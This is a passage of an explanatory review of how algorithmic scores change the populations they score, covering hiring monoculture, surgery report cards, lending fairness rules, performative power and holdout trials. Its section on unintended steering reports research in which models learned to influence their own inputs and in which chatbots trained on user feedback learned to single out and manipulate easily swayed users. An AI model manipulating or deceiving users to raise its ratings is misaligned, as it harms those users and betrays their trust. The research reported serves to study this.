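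That comparison is weak evidence because the experimenters made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Suppose that half of a group are strong and face a 20% chance of rejection at each of two companies, while the other half are weak and face a 60% chance. The average is 40%, so the baseline for two rejections is 16%. But even if the companies decide separately, both reject 4% of the strong applicants and 36% of the weak ones, or 20% overall. The four extra points come from differences between the applicants. The pymetrics data include no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so we can't tell how much of the excess came from such differences.

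### How many applications are enough

Applying more widely should help. To find out how much, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through models for jobs they had never applied for. This worked for 939 people and 495 models, and every person received at least 52 recommendations.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that had scored someone with an overlapping set of applications. This gave the average person 145 models instead of about one. When they drew models at random from each person's list, it took 25 applications to bring systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

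The exact number is unreliable because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. The gap between 25 and 10 has the same weakness as the earlier comparison, since weaker applicants would need to apply more often under any sensible system. As practical advice, 25 is probably too low, because it gets nearly everyone one recommendation, and a recruiter can still turn them down after that.

### Race and the four-fifths rule

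Bommasani and colleagues also checked whether the models recommended some racial groups less often than others. American regulators use a rough test called the four-fifths rule, under which a position has an adverse impact on a group if that group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate and the gap is statistically significant.

Taken together, the pymetrics models pass this test, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But combining positions can hide large differences. If one employer selects 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and another does the reverse, the combined rates can be equal even though both employers fail the test. The table shows each position separately, leaving out those where too few people gave their race.

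| Group | Recommended overall | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 | 0.8% |

If everyone had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, so the true numbers are probably higher.

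The games behind these results include no questions about race, and the vendor tried to remove bias from each model. The results are good evidence that a vendor's average can hide problems at particular employers. They are weaker evidence about monoculture itself, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared if each employer had used a different vendor. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer, but it doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination.

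### The same number of jobs

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people worry too much about systemic rejection. Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and there are three candidates, A, B and C. If both firms use a ranking that puts A first, B second and C third, one firm hires A, the other hires B, and C gets no job. If the firms use different rankings, C may get a job, but then A or B goes without. With three people and two jobs, one person will be left out, so a shared algorithm affects who is left out but not how many people are.

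This argument points to a gap in the evidence from pymetrics. If ten companies reject a person, they still fill their positions with other people, so the 4% does not measure extra unemployment.

Critics of monoculture, especially the philosopher Kathleen Creel, one of Bommasani's co-authors, argue that people also lose something when no human considers their application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered does little for someone who still doesn't get the job, apart from perhaps providing some encouragement or interview practice. They compare an applicant whom the software screens out to a team that misses the playoffs and can no longer win the championship, but had a chance when the season began. The comparison works better for an applicant who could have prepared differently than for one whose old game results decided the outcome before they applied.

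A shared algorithm might also leave the same people out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm will take new qualifications and recent work into account, and that separate algorithms can exclude the same people just as persistently. Suppose two firms each hire their top-ranked candidate. One ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms again hire A and C, and B is still out of work.

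The example shows that using separate algorithms doesn't guarantee that different people are rejected each time. It doesn't show how often the same people are rejected repeatedly in practice, but this matters. Two people out of work for one year each add as much to unemployment as one person out of work for two, but a long spell without work can make a person harder to employ. If an algorithm counts that gap against the applicant, the first rejection makes the next more likely.

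The argument from a fixed number of jobs also applies to only one market at a time. Suppose 10 of 100 people will go without a job and 10 will go without a flat, whatever scores employers and landlords use. If the two scores are unrelated, about one person will go without both, but if employers and landlords use the same score, the same ten people could go without both. Rona-Tas worries about this situation, and Hedden and Raghavan's argument doesn't make it less serious.

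They find that if every available algorithm puts some racial group at the very bottom, sharing one algorithm is sure to exclude a group, whereas using several different ones may not. If no algorithm is that extreme, sharing one can't exclude a whole group, but several together still could. They add that bias is easier to find when a single ranking determines who gets hired. The pymetrics study is a modest example, since one vendor's records revealed problems at many employers.

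### Better for each firm, worse for both

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. They describe a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a shared one that is slightly more accurate. Each may be better off with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two may hire better people if both use their own.

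In an invented example, three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to any firm. Both a firm's own ranking and the shared ranking can contain errors. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely to occur when it is the firm's own, and 0.46 times as likely when it is the shared one. The shared ranking is therefore slightly better, putting the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a firm's own. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

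| | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| This firm uses the shared ranking | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whichever ranking the other uses, so both adopt it and get 123.6 each. They would have got 124.1 each if both had kept their own rankings, because the second firm could then spot a good candidate whom the first had missed, instead of making the same mistake.

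The loss in this case is less than half a percent. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work proving that if firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is usually much smaller. A firm that can find good people the shared algorithm misses has a reason to look for them.

Independent algorithms do much better in another model, by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, in which many firms each use their own algorithm and a candidate needs only one high score to get an offer. As the number of firms grows, the best candidates become almost certain to get the jobs. But this requires large errors to be rare. If they are common enough, a candidate's highest score mostly reflects luck, and hiring becomes no better than a lottery. Real firms' mistakes are also far from independent. For example, many managers overrate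 attractive candidates, and many algorithms learn from similar data.

Hedden and Raghavan's main defence is that a shared algorithm could average the scores from many different ones. If ten algorithms make independent errors with a typical size of 0.5, their average has a typical error of about 0.16. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm produced the best hires, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They concede that building one may not be practical. Someone would have to collect ten sets of data and pay for ten assessments, losing much of the saving that attracts employers to a shared vendor. Pymetrics built many different models, but they all relied on the same games, so averaging them would not have corrected for a candidate's one bad session.

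Applicants may even prefer a shared ranking if they do well on it. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone who gets one offer under a shared ranking gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite job. With separate rankings, a successful applicant may have to settle for the only firm that made them an offer.

Hedden and Raghavan note that when firms share a score, applicants have a single target to game, and learning to beat it helps them at every firm. With separate algorithms, an applicant may still be tempted to pick one firm and game its test. An average of several algorithms would be harder to game, just as it is harder for a student to fake both a test and the homework than only one of them.

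### When every firm wants the same person

The number of people hired isn't always fixed. If ten firms interview the same top candidate, nine will lose that candidate, and some may leave a position empty. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies this problem with a model in which every firm sees the same score for each applicant, the chance that the applicant will pass an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited number of people, and all firms choose whom to interview at the same time.

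Suppose two firms can each interview one candidate. One candidate has a 90% chance of passing and another has 80%, and anyone who passes at one firm would also pass at the other. If both firms interview the top candidate, they hire 0.9 people between them on average. If they interview different candidates, they hire 1.7. The firms can split up without a coordinator if each knows what the other is doing, because a firm has a 45% chance of a hire if it competes for the top candidate and an 80% chance if it interviews the second one alone.

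Firms acting in their own interest don't always split up when they should. If the second candidate had only a 40% chance of passing, both firms would still compete for the first, although splitting up would raise the expected number of hires from 0.9 to 1.3. But Baek and colleagues show that with many firms and few interviews each, the loss from self-interest almost disappears. Firms that consider their competitors then hire far more people in total than firms that go down the list, and the ratio between the two totals approaches the number of firms as interviews per firm become very few. A sensible firm might even interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth but skip the second, where it expects too much competition.

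Firms don't know whom their rivals are interviewing, and Baek and colleagues find that a firm could need hundreds of past cases to infer this from its own records. They conclude that a shared hiring platform should tell firms how many others are interested in each applicant, and that without this information the platform may do more harm than good.

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge crowding as an exception to their argument. The size of the exception depends on what happens after a firm loses its first choice. Baek and colleagues' model has no second round, so the job stays empty. An employer that can go back to its list the next day will usually fill the job with someone else, so the main effect is a delay. Neither paper measures how often real jobs stay empty for this reason.

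### Candidates nobody tries

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that if an algorithm always picks the people who look best, its users never find out when it was wrong about the others. The lender described earlier, which refused every freelancer, had this problem. If several lenders used different models, one of them might approve some freelancers and find out whether they repay.

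Computer scientists study this with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several levers with unknown average payouts and learns only about the lever they pull. Someone who always chooses the lever with the best record so far may abandon the best one after a few unlucky pulls. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, with two levers and enough time, separate groups of such players are more likely than one large group to gather enough evidence to identify the better lever, because bad luck in one group doesn't put off the others.

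Hiring differs from slot machines because two firms can't employ the same person full-time. Even with a shared ranking, most firms have to try people the algorithm rates lower. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of firms choosing among 100 candidates over 200 rounds, separate algorithms still led to better hires than a shared one of the same quality, and an observer could learn more about the candidates. A shared algorithm that combined all the firms' initial information led to the best hires of the three, and the observer could learn about as much as with separate algorithms.

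These simulations assume that all firms learn how well every new employee performs, including those who work for a rival. Lending comes fairly close to this, because lenders report repayments to credit bureaus. Employers rarely share performance reviews, so other firms may never learn what one firm discovers. That weakens the case for separate algorithms in hiring, but it also makes the combined algorithm harder to build.

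A shared algorithm could explore deliberately by ranking some candidates higher because their scores are uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan mention a study using data from a large company in which such an algorithm selected a more diverse group, because its predictions were less certain for candidates from minority backgrounds. An employer may not want to do this, since it takes the risk on the candidate while everyone who uses the algorithm benefits from the result.

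### What the hiring data can decide

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues measured how often one vendor's models recommended the same person and found far more agreement than their baseline predicts. Hedden and Raghavan are concerned with who ends up employed. Both could be right, because people can face very similar decisions from many employers without any change in the total number of jobs.

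The pymetrics data can't settle the larger dispute because they cover only recommendations. They don't record whom employers hired, how well those people worked, or what happened to the people whom every model rejected. Some of the rejected people may have soon found jobs at companies that didn't use pymetrics, while others may have been poor candidates whom any employer would have turned down. The data also come from one vendor with an unusual, game-based method, and software that reads CVs could produce more or less agreement.

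Hedden and Raghavan's case has the opposite weakness, since it rests on models and simulations. Their claim about the number of jobs is almost arithmetic if that number is fixed, but whether the same people stay unemployed for longer depends on how real labour markets work. They call for studies of natural experiments, in which employers start or stop using a shared algorithm for reasons unrelated to their applicants. For instance, if several large employers in one city dropped a vendor they shared, researchers could compare how long the people it had rejected took to find work before and after the change.

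## How a scored population drifts from the stated goal

Goal drift occurs when a scored population, or the institutions using the score, move away from the score's original purpose. Change that serves that purpose isn't drift. The student borrowers who got emails about their credit scores, for example, changed by paying on time, which is what lenders wanted.

A job centre that wants to get people into lasting work can't tell for years whether it has succeeded, so it might score clients on their chance of finding any job within three months. Once managers reward advisers for this figure, advisers push clients towards short contracts, and a quick job becomes a worse sign of lasting work, as Goodhart's law would predict. Clients learn that taking a training course lowers their score and stop enrolling, so they become easier to place but less skilled. If a contractor runs the centre for a fee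 per placement, it has a reason to pick clients who would have found work anyway. After a few years, new advisers may believe that helping someone means placing them quickly.

These changes need different fixes. Recording who still has a job after two years would give the centre a better proxy, but the contractor would still prefer easy clients. Paying the contractor a flat fee would remove that preference, but it wouldn't change the minds of advisers who believe in quick placements. Those advisers are unlikely to complain, so the centre could drift from its goal without anyone reporting a problem.

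### Surgeons and the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York State began publishing death rates for hospitals that performed coronary bypass surgery, and soon for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania started publishing similar report cards in 1992. The goal was to improve care by helping patients avoid bad hospitals and giving those hospitals a reason to get better. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases wouldn't look worse.

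The adjustment only works for risks that the formula includes. Suppose a surgeon has 80 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of dying in surgery and 20 very ill ones. The formula gives the very ill patients a 6% risk, but the surgeon can see at the bedside that it is 12%. The formula predicts 2.8 deaths in total, but the surgeon should expect 4, which would look like poor surgery. Refusing the 20 would make the surgeon's expected record average. If those patients face a 25% risk of death without the operation, refusing them adds 2.6 expected deaths, none of which would appear on the surgeon's report card.

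In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether this happened. They used records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. As their main safeguard, they followed everyone who had a heart attack, as well as those who had a bypass. Surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, so declining to operate on sick patients can't improve the results for that whole group.

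After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to patients elsewhere. Their hospital costs in the year before surgery, a rough measure of illness, fell by about 4% to 5%. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, with the extra operations going to healthier people. Very ill patients became more likely to be treated at hospitals suited to them. But overall costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

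Other researchers reached more favorable conclusions. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths among New York's Medicare bypass patients fell by 33% from 1987 to 1992, compared with 19% nationally, and saw no sign that more New Yorkers had to leave the state for surgery. Yet Ghali and colleagues (1997) found a similar fall in Massachusetts, which published no report cards at the time. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, and 63% said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients.

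Much of this evidence is compatible, because a death rate per operation falls both when surgeons improve and when they turn away patients whose risk the formula understates. The heart attack data are better suited to judging whether care improved, though they cover only a few years and two states, where other things may have changed too. Some surgeons did improve. Kolstad (2013) found that Pennsylvania surgeons responded to learning how they compared with their peers, about four times as strongly as they responded to the chance of attracting more patients.

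### A lending rule that can lower the scores it was meant to raise

Rules meant to protect people can also drift from their purpose. An American bank that maximises profit will usually approve a smaller share of Black applicants than of white ones, because Black applicants have lower credit scores on average. One proposed remedy is to make the bank approve the same share of applicants from both groups. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how such a rule affects the disadvantaged group's later scores.

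In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If *ρ* is the chance of repayment, a loan changes the borrower's score by an average of

75*ρ* − 150(1 − *ρ*) = 225*ρ* − 150,

which is positive only when *ρ* is above two thirds. A refusal changes nothing. The next table applies this formula to an invented group with five equal bands of applicants, where the bank lends to the safest band first.

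| Share of the group that gets a loan | Repayment chance of the band just added | Average score change in that band | Average score change in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 80% | +30 | +16.5 |
| 60% | 70% | +7.5 | +18 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +10.5 |
| 100% | 30% | −82.5 | −6 |

Suppose a default costs the bank three times what it earns on a repaid loan. The bank then breaks even on borrowers with a 75% chance of repaying, so without any rule it lends to 40% of the group. A rule that raises this share to 60% helps the group a little. At 80%, the group's average score still rises, but by less than without the rule. At about 93% the average does not change, and at 100% it falls.

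Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score as long as it stops lending before loans start to hurt borrowers. It plausibly does stop that early, since it can lose the whole loan but gains only the interest. Forcing the bank to lend past that point can lower the group's average score. If the bank must approve the same share of each group, and the disadvantaged group is small, that share will mostly suit the larger group. Small disadvantaged groups are therefore the most likely to get too many loans.

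A different rule requires the bank to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. This tends to make lending more cautious, but in some populations it leads the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

In the credit scores that Milli and colleagues also used, requiring equal lending rates across groups lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan. When a default cost ten times those earnings, the bank was stricter with everyone, and the same rule didn't lower the average. Requiring equal lending rates only among people who would repay didn't lower it in either case.

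The scores were real, but the responses to loans were assumptions, and the simulation covered one round of lending. Extra lending will help more often if a refusal also hurts people, as some of the credit studies suggest, or if the bank underestimates the group and so lends too little to begin with. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) points out that the credit score is a proxy for financial well-being here, and a family might reasonably accept a lower score in return for a loan that paid for urgent medical treatment.

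### When the lender gains from worse borrowers

A fairer rule doesn't have to cost the lender anything in the long run. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) looked at applicants just below the bank's break-even point in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. Lending to these applicants costs the bank very little now, and those who repay come back as safer customers. In simulations with the same kind of credit data, when a rule gave fairness little or no weight, some fairer rule eventually served both the bank and the borrowers at least as well, and at least one of them better.

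That result assumes the bank counts only what it gains and loses on the loans it makes. A bank that judges itself by accuracy can do better when borrowers become less likely to repay. Suppose it lends to an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying, so that any decision will be wrong half the time. If the applicant repays, their chance of repaying next time rises to 55%, and if they default it falls to 25%. Next time the bank will be wrong 45% of the time if the applicant repaid and 25% of the time if they defaulted, or 35% on average. The average chance of repayment has dropped from 50% to 40%, yet the bank's error rate has fallen by 15 points, mostly because defaulters have become easier to recognise.

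Some fairness measures have the same flaw. Suppose the bank counts a refusal as unfair only if the applicant would have repaid. If going without credit damages people's finances badly enough, some of those the bank refused will no longer be able to repay, and refusing them again won't count as unfair. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the bank's measured fairness can then improve because it has harmed the people it refused.

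### When people adopt the score as their goal

People can also drift by changing what they want, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. *Value Capture* (2024) describes people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and start making decisions by that version instead. Someone starts walking for their health and ends up walking for the step count, or a student goes to university out of curiosity and leaves caring mainly about grades.

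Value capture differs from gaming because a person who games a score still knows that it isn't the goal. A dean who moves weak students into a part-time programme to protect the school's rank is gaming the ranking. If the dean gives up a mission to train lawyers for a poor region because they now equate a higher rank with a better school, they have adopted the values built into the ranking. The law school staff who thought the rankings were nonsense but still dreaded a fall in rank were somewhere in between.

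In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why points are enjoyable in games but deadening at work. Players choose a game and care intensely about its points for an evening, whereas people rarely choose the metrics institutions apply to them, which can last a whole career. Large organisations need figures that mean the same thing to strangers in different offices, so those figures leave out whatever takes local knowledge to understand. People who adopt such a figure as a goal take on values that were designed for record-keeping.

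Adopting a goal from outside isn't always harmful. A borrower who becomes proud of a high credit score for its own sake still pays the bills on time, and a beginner in any job may need a crude standard before developing a better one. The harm depends on how far the score differs from what the person cared about before, and on whether they can still notice the difference. Nguyen argues mainly from examples and doesn't estimate how common value capture is. The interviews with freelancers who saw their platform score as an extension of themselves don't provide an estimate either. Satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to detect value capture, because someone who has adopted the score as a goal will be pleased when it rises.

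### Performative power

A score can't move people far if they have little reason to respond to it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm could move a population if it tried:

*P* = the largest value, over all actions *f* open to the firm, of the average distance between *z*(*u*) and *z_f*(*u*).

Here *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s current data, and *z_f*(*u*) is what their data would be if the firm took action *f*, such as introducing a new model. The investigator chooses which data to include and how to measure distance.

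In the earlier lending example, a loan is worth 100 to every applicant and each point added to a credit score costs 5, so nobody will add more than 20 points. Suppose there are 200 applicants, one at each score from 600 to 799. With a single cut-off of 720, only the 20 people from 700 to 719 raise their scores. They add 210 points in total, an average of about one point across all 200 applicants. If the lender could instead set each applicant's cut-off 20 points above their current score, everyone would add 20 points. Personal cut-offs would therefore make the lender about twenty times as powerful. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalisation always maximises a firm's power in this kind of market.

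A lender has less power over applicants when they have alternatives. If applicants can get a loan worth 60 elsewhere, this lender's loan is worth only 40 more, and nobody will add more than 8 points to get it. In a simplified model with two identical firms, competition removes this power completely, because applicants go to whichever firm demands less. If the firms collude, they regain a monopolist's power. The effect may be similar when all lenders rely on one credit score, even without an agreement, because applicants have no easier test to turn to.

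The measure helps to separate predicting people from steering them. A firm that predicts takes the population as it is and looks for the model that fits it best. A firm that steers chooses a model partly for the population it will produce. For instance, a video platform could favour creators who make the same kind of video every week because their popularity is easier to forecast. The most a firm can gain from steering is limited by its power:

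loss from ordinary training ≤ lowest possible loss + 4*LP*,

where *L* is the most the loss can change when a person's data move by one unit. A firm with almost no performative power might as well just predict. In a market of many small firms, each one does so, and the population ends up at a stable point. A monopolist can aim for the performative optimum instead, which may mean making people more predictable.

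High performative power doesn't prove that a firm is steering anyone, or that the steering is harmful. A public health service, for example, might need a lot of performative power.

### Steering that nobody intended

A system that learns from its own results might also learn to steer the population it scores without being told to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning more about its readers or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

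Krueger and colleagues built a small test for this. A model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the right answer was always zero. However, wrongly predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict in the next round. Models with ordinary training almost always gave the right answer. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to give the wrong answer. Each copy was still trained only to reduce its immediate error, but selection favoured copies that had made their own later predictions easier.

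In a simulated news service, this kind of training made predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The readership usually narrowed to a single type of reader. Krueger and colleagues had built influence over readers into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can exploit influence where it exists. Moving the models between environments, so that none benefited from its own influence, largely removed the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service.

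Lenders and hospitals also choose between models. Choosing by AUC could have the same effect, even if developers trained every model only on past records, because a model's AUC can rise when it helps cause the defaults or deaths it predicts. Nobody has shown this happening at a real lender.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider systems that can change what people want. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later showing +100. Over three rounds the ratings total +100, so a system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him. Using only his original preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight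 ways of choosing which preferences count. Each either rewards questionable influence or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing.

Their examples are deliberately simple, but later work has found similar behaviour in actual language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally.

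The closest evidence from a live system comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), a study of a large Chinese video platform that tried to get users to go to bed in spring 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform's algorithm slightly boosted short clips of celebrities telling viewers to sleep. Randomly chosen users each got at most one boosted clip. Their late-night use rose to 14.75% above other users' during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

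A platform that earns money from attention ran a campaign to reduce use, but late-night use rose. Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed an interest in celebrity content that the algorithm had missed, and that it then adjusted people's feeds to match. The increase is well supported, but the explanation is less certain because they couldn't observe the algorithm updating. In the following weeks, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations was only 0.6% above its usual level, while the share for games was 3.9% higher. People who stay up later may also just watch different things.

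*Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an older Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, in which changing what users saw changed the emotions they expressed. The experiment shows that a platform can influence how a population behaves, but the experimenters chose the change, so it doesn't show that an algorithm will learn to do the same to raise its own score. The evidence for that still comes mainly from simulations.

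### Who gets to choose the direction

Some institutions score people in order to change what happens to them. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help, hoping the predictions turn out wrong. Scores have also measurably improved behaviour, as with the student borrowers and the Pennsylvania surgeons, so treating every effect of a score as contamination would mean giving up real benefits.

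Fybish and Susnjak use Khosrowi's names for the two sides of this dispute. The appraisal view welcomes a prediction's good effects, while the mitigation view tries to cancel out all its effects. Khosrowi's worry about credibility applies to the appraisal view. Suppose a school district reports a 40% chance of graduation for a pupil whose real chance is 60%, because the lower figure brings more help. If the pupil graduates, nobody can tell whether the help worked or the forecast was too low, and after a few such cases teachers may stop believing the forecasts.

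The mitigation view is less neutral than it looks. A lender has to charge some interest rate, so to cancel the effect of its own rates it must decide which rates count as normal, and the share of borrowers who default would differ under each choice. In the case of the struggling pupils, cancelling the effects would also have removed the help they received.

If some steering is unavoidable, someone has to decide where it should lead. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could aim directly at raising a disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the five-band example, the bank would lend to 60% of the group. This is more honest than hoping equal lending rates will have the same effect, but someone still has to choose the limit and decide that credit scores are the right thing to raise.

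The scorer knows the system best but often profits from a particular answer. The people scored have the most at stake, though the score may already have changed what they want. Carroll and colleagues point out that mathematics can't determine whose preferences should count, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. For example, if Bob had hated running at first and come to love it, many people would approve of the AI that kept nagging him.

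Steering seems easiest to defend when people wanted the result beforehand, know what the scorer is doing and can refuse without losing much. The emails to student borrowers come close to meeting these conditions, since almost everyone wants to avoid late fees and anyone could ignore the messages. Applicants can't refuse a required hiring test without losing their chance at the job. Public control isn't enough by itself to justify steering. Elected governments backed the surgery report cards and had a goal that almost everyone shared, but the patients whom surgeons became reluctant to treat had no say in how the states measured good care.

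## How to measure what a score does to a population

A score can look accurate because it describes people well, or because decisions based on it have changed them to match it. The lender that kept retraining its model ended up with perfect calibration and a third more defaults. Measuring a score's effect requires comparing the people it affects with similar people it doesn't affect, or recording things its owner normally ignores.

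### Why routine checks miss the change

Much monitoring tracks a model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for example, describes an alarm that goes off when a model's average error rises too far above its level at launch. The alarm would go off if a recession made a model useless. But when the hospital in the earlier example withdrew treatment from its sickest patients, the model's squared error fell as more of them died, so the alarm would have missed the harm.

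A change in AUC is also hard to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a medical centre that used to give radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer and now gives it only to those with the longest predicted survival. If the AUC rises, the patients who no longer get radiotherapy must be dying sooner, since nothing changed for the others. But if the centre had previously treated nobody, the same rise would mean the newly treated patients are living longer. This reasoning works only in simple cases, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it for finding past harm, not as a substitute for a trial.

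Other alarms track recorded facts about people, such as applicants' average income. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), changes in these facts correlate only weakly with a loss of performance, and they don't show what caused the shift. Applicants' average income might fall because of a recession, or because richer applicants have moved to a rival that scores them more favorably.

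Bias audits also go out of date. Fybish and Susnjak cite work showing that models fair in training can become unfair in use. Repeating the audit doesn't always help. Suppose an employer's model recommends 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another, a ratio of 0.70, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. People in the second group hear about the low rate, and the next year only 60 of them apply. The model recommends 30. Both groups' rates are now 50% and the employer passes, although the model recommended fewer people from the second group than before.

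A model can pass every check on its own population and still be a poor choice. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an organisation can confirm a model is stable by examining that model alone. To learn whether another model would have been better, the organisation has to know what population the other model would have produced.

### Random holdouts

In a holdout, an organisation randomly selects some people to be judged without the score and uses the score for the rest. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so a later difference in their outcomes measures the score's effect. The organisation needs a workable way to make decisions without the score, and records of what happens to everyone in both groups.

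When police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or let the person go on a signature. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases where the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% of cases where the judge had. But the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following them automatically would have tended to produce worse ones.

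Wrong decisions are hard to count because nobody sees how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released on a signature. This is called the selective labels problem, and the holdout avoids it. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases ten more of these people with the score than without it, the judge also demands bail from about ten fewer of them. The trial can therefore measure the difference in mistakes between the groups without knowing the total in either one. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the same assessment, in Utah, to compare judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone.

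A holdout can still give a wrong estimate of what full use of a score would do. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score in only half of all cases may largely ignore it. In an extreme example, if a judge followed the score only after seeing it in more than 60% of cases, a trial that showed it in 50% would find no effect, yet full use would change every decision on which the judge and the score disagree. Judges may also stop responding if they see too many high-risk warnings or too many mistakes. Experimenters can test whether the share of cases with a score affects how judges respond by varying that share between judges.

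Holding out individuals also misses effects that reach everyone. A borrower who inflates their income because lenders use a model will do so whether or not they land in the holdout, so gaming will be equally common in both groups. A held-out job applicant still competes with scored applicants for the same jobs. Randomising whole branches or towns can catch some of these effects, if people in one place don't react to what happens in another. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly recommend randomising which caregivers in hospitals have access to a model.

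### How many people a holdout needs

Duarte and Fonseca found that an extra counted inquiry raised default by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier derogatory marks. Suppose a lender wants to know whether its own score has an effect of that size, and that 20% of these borrowers would default without it. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each arm of a trial is

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

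where *p* is the default rate without the score and *d* is the change to detect. The 16 reflects two conventions: a 5% chance of a false alarm when the score has no effect, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. Here *n* is 16 × 0.2 × 0.8/0.032², or 2,500. A more exact formula, which allows for the higher default rate in the scored arm, gives about 2,600.

| Rise in default to detect | People needed in each arm |
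|---|---|
| 6.4 points | 625 |
| 3.2 points | 2,500 |
| 1.6 points | 10,000 |
| 0.8 points | 40,000 |

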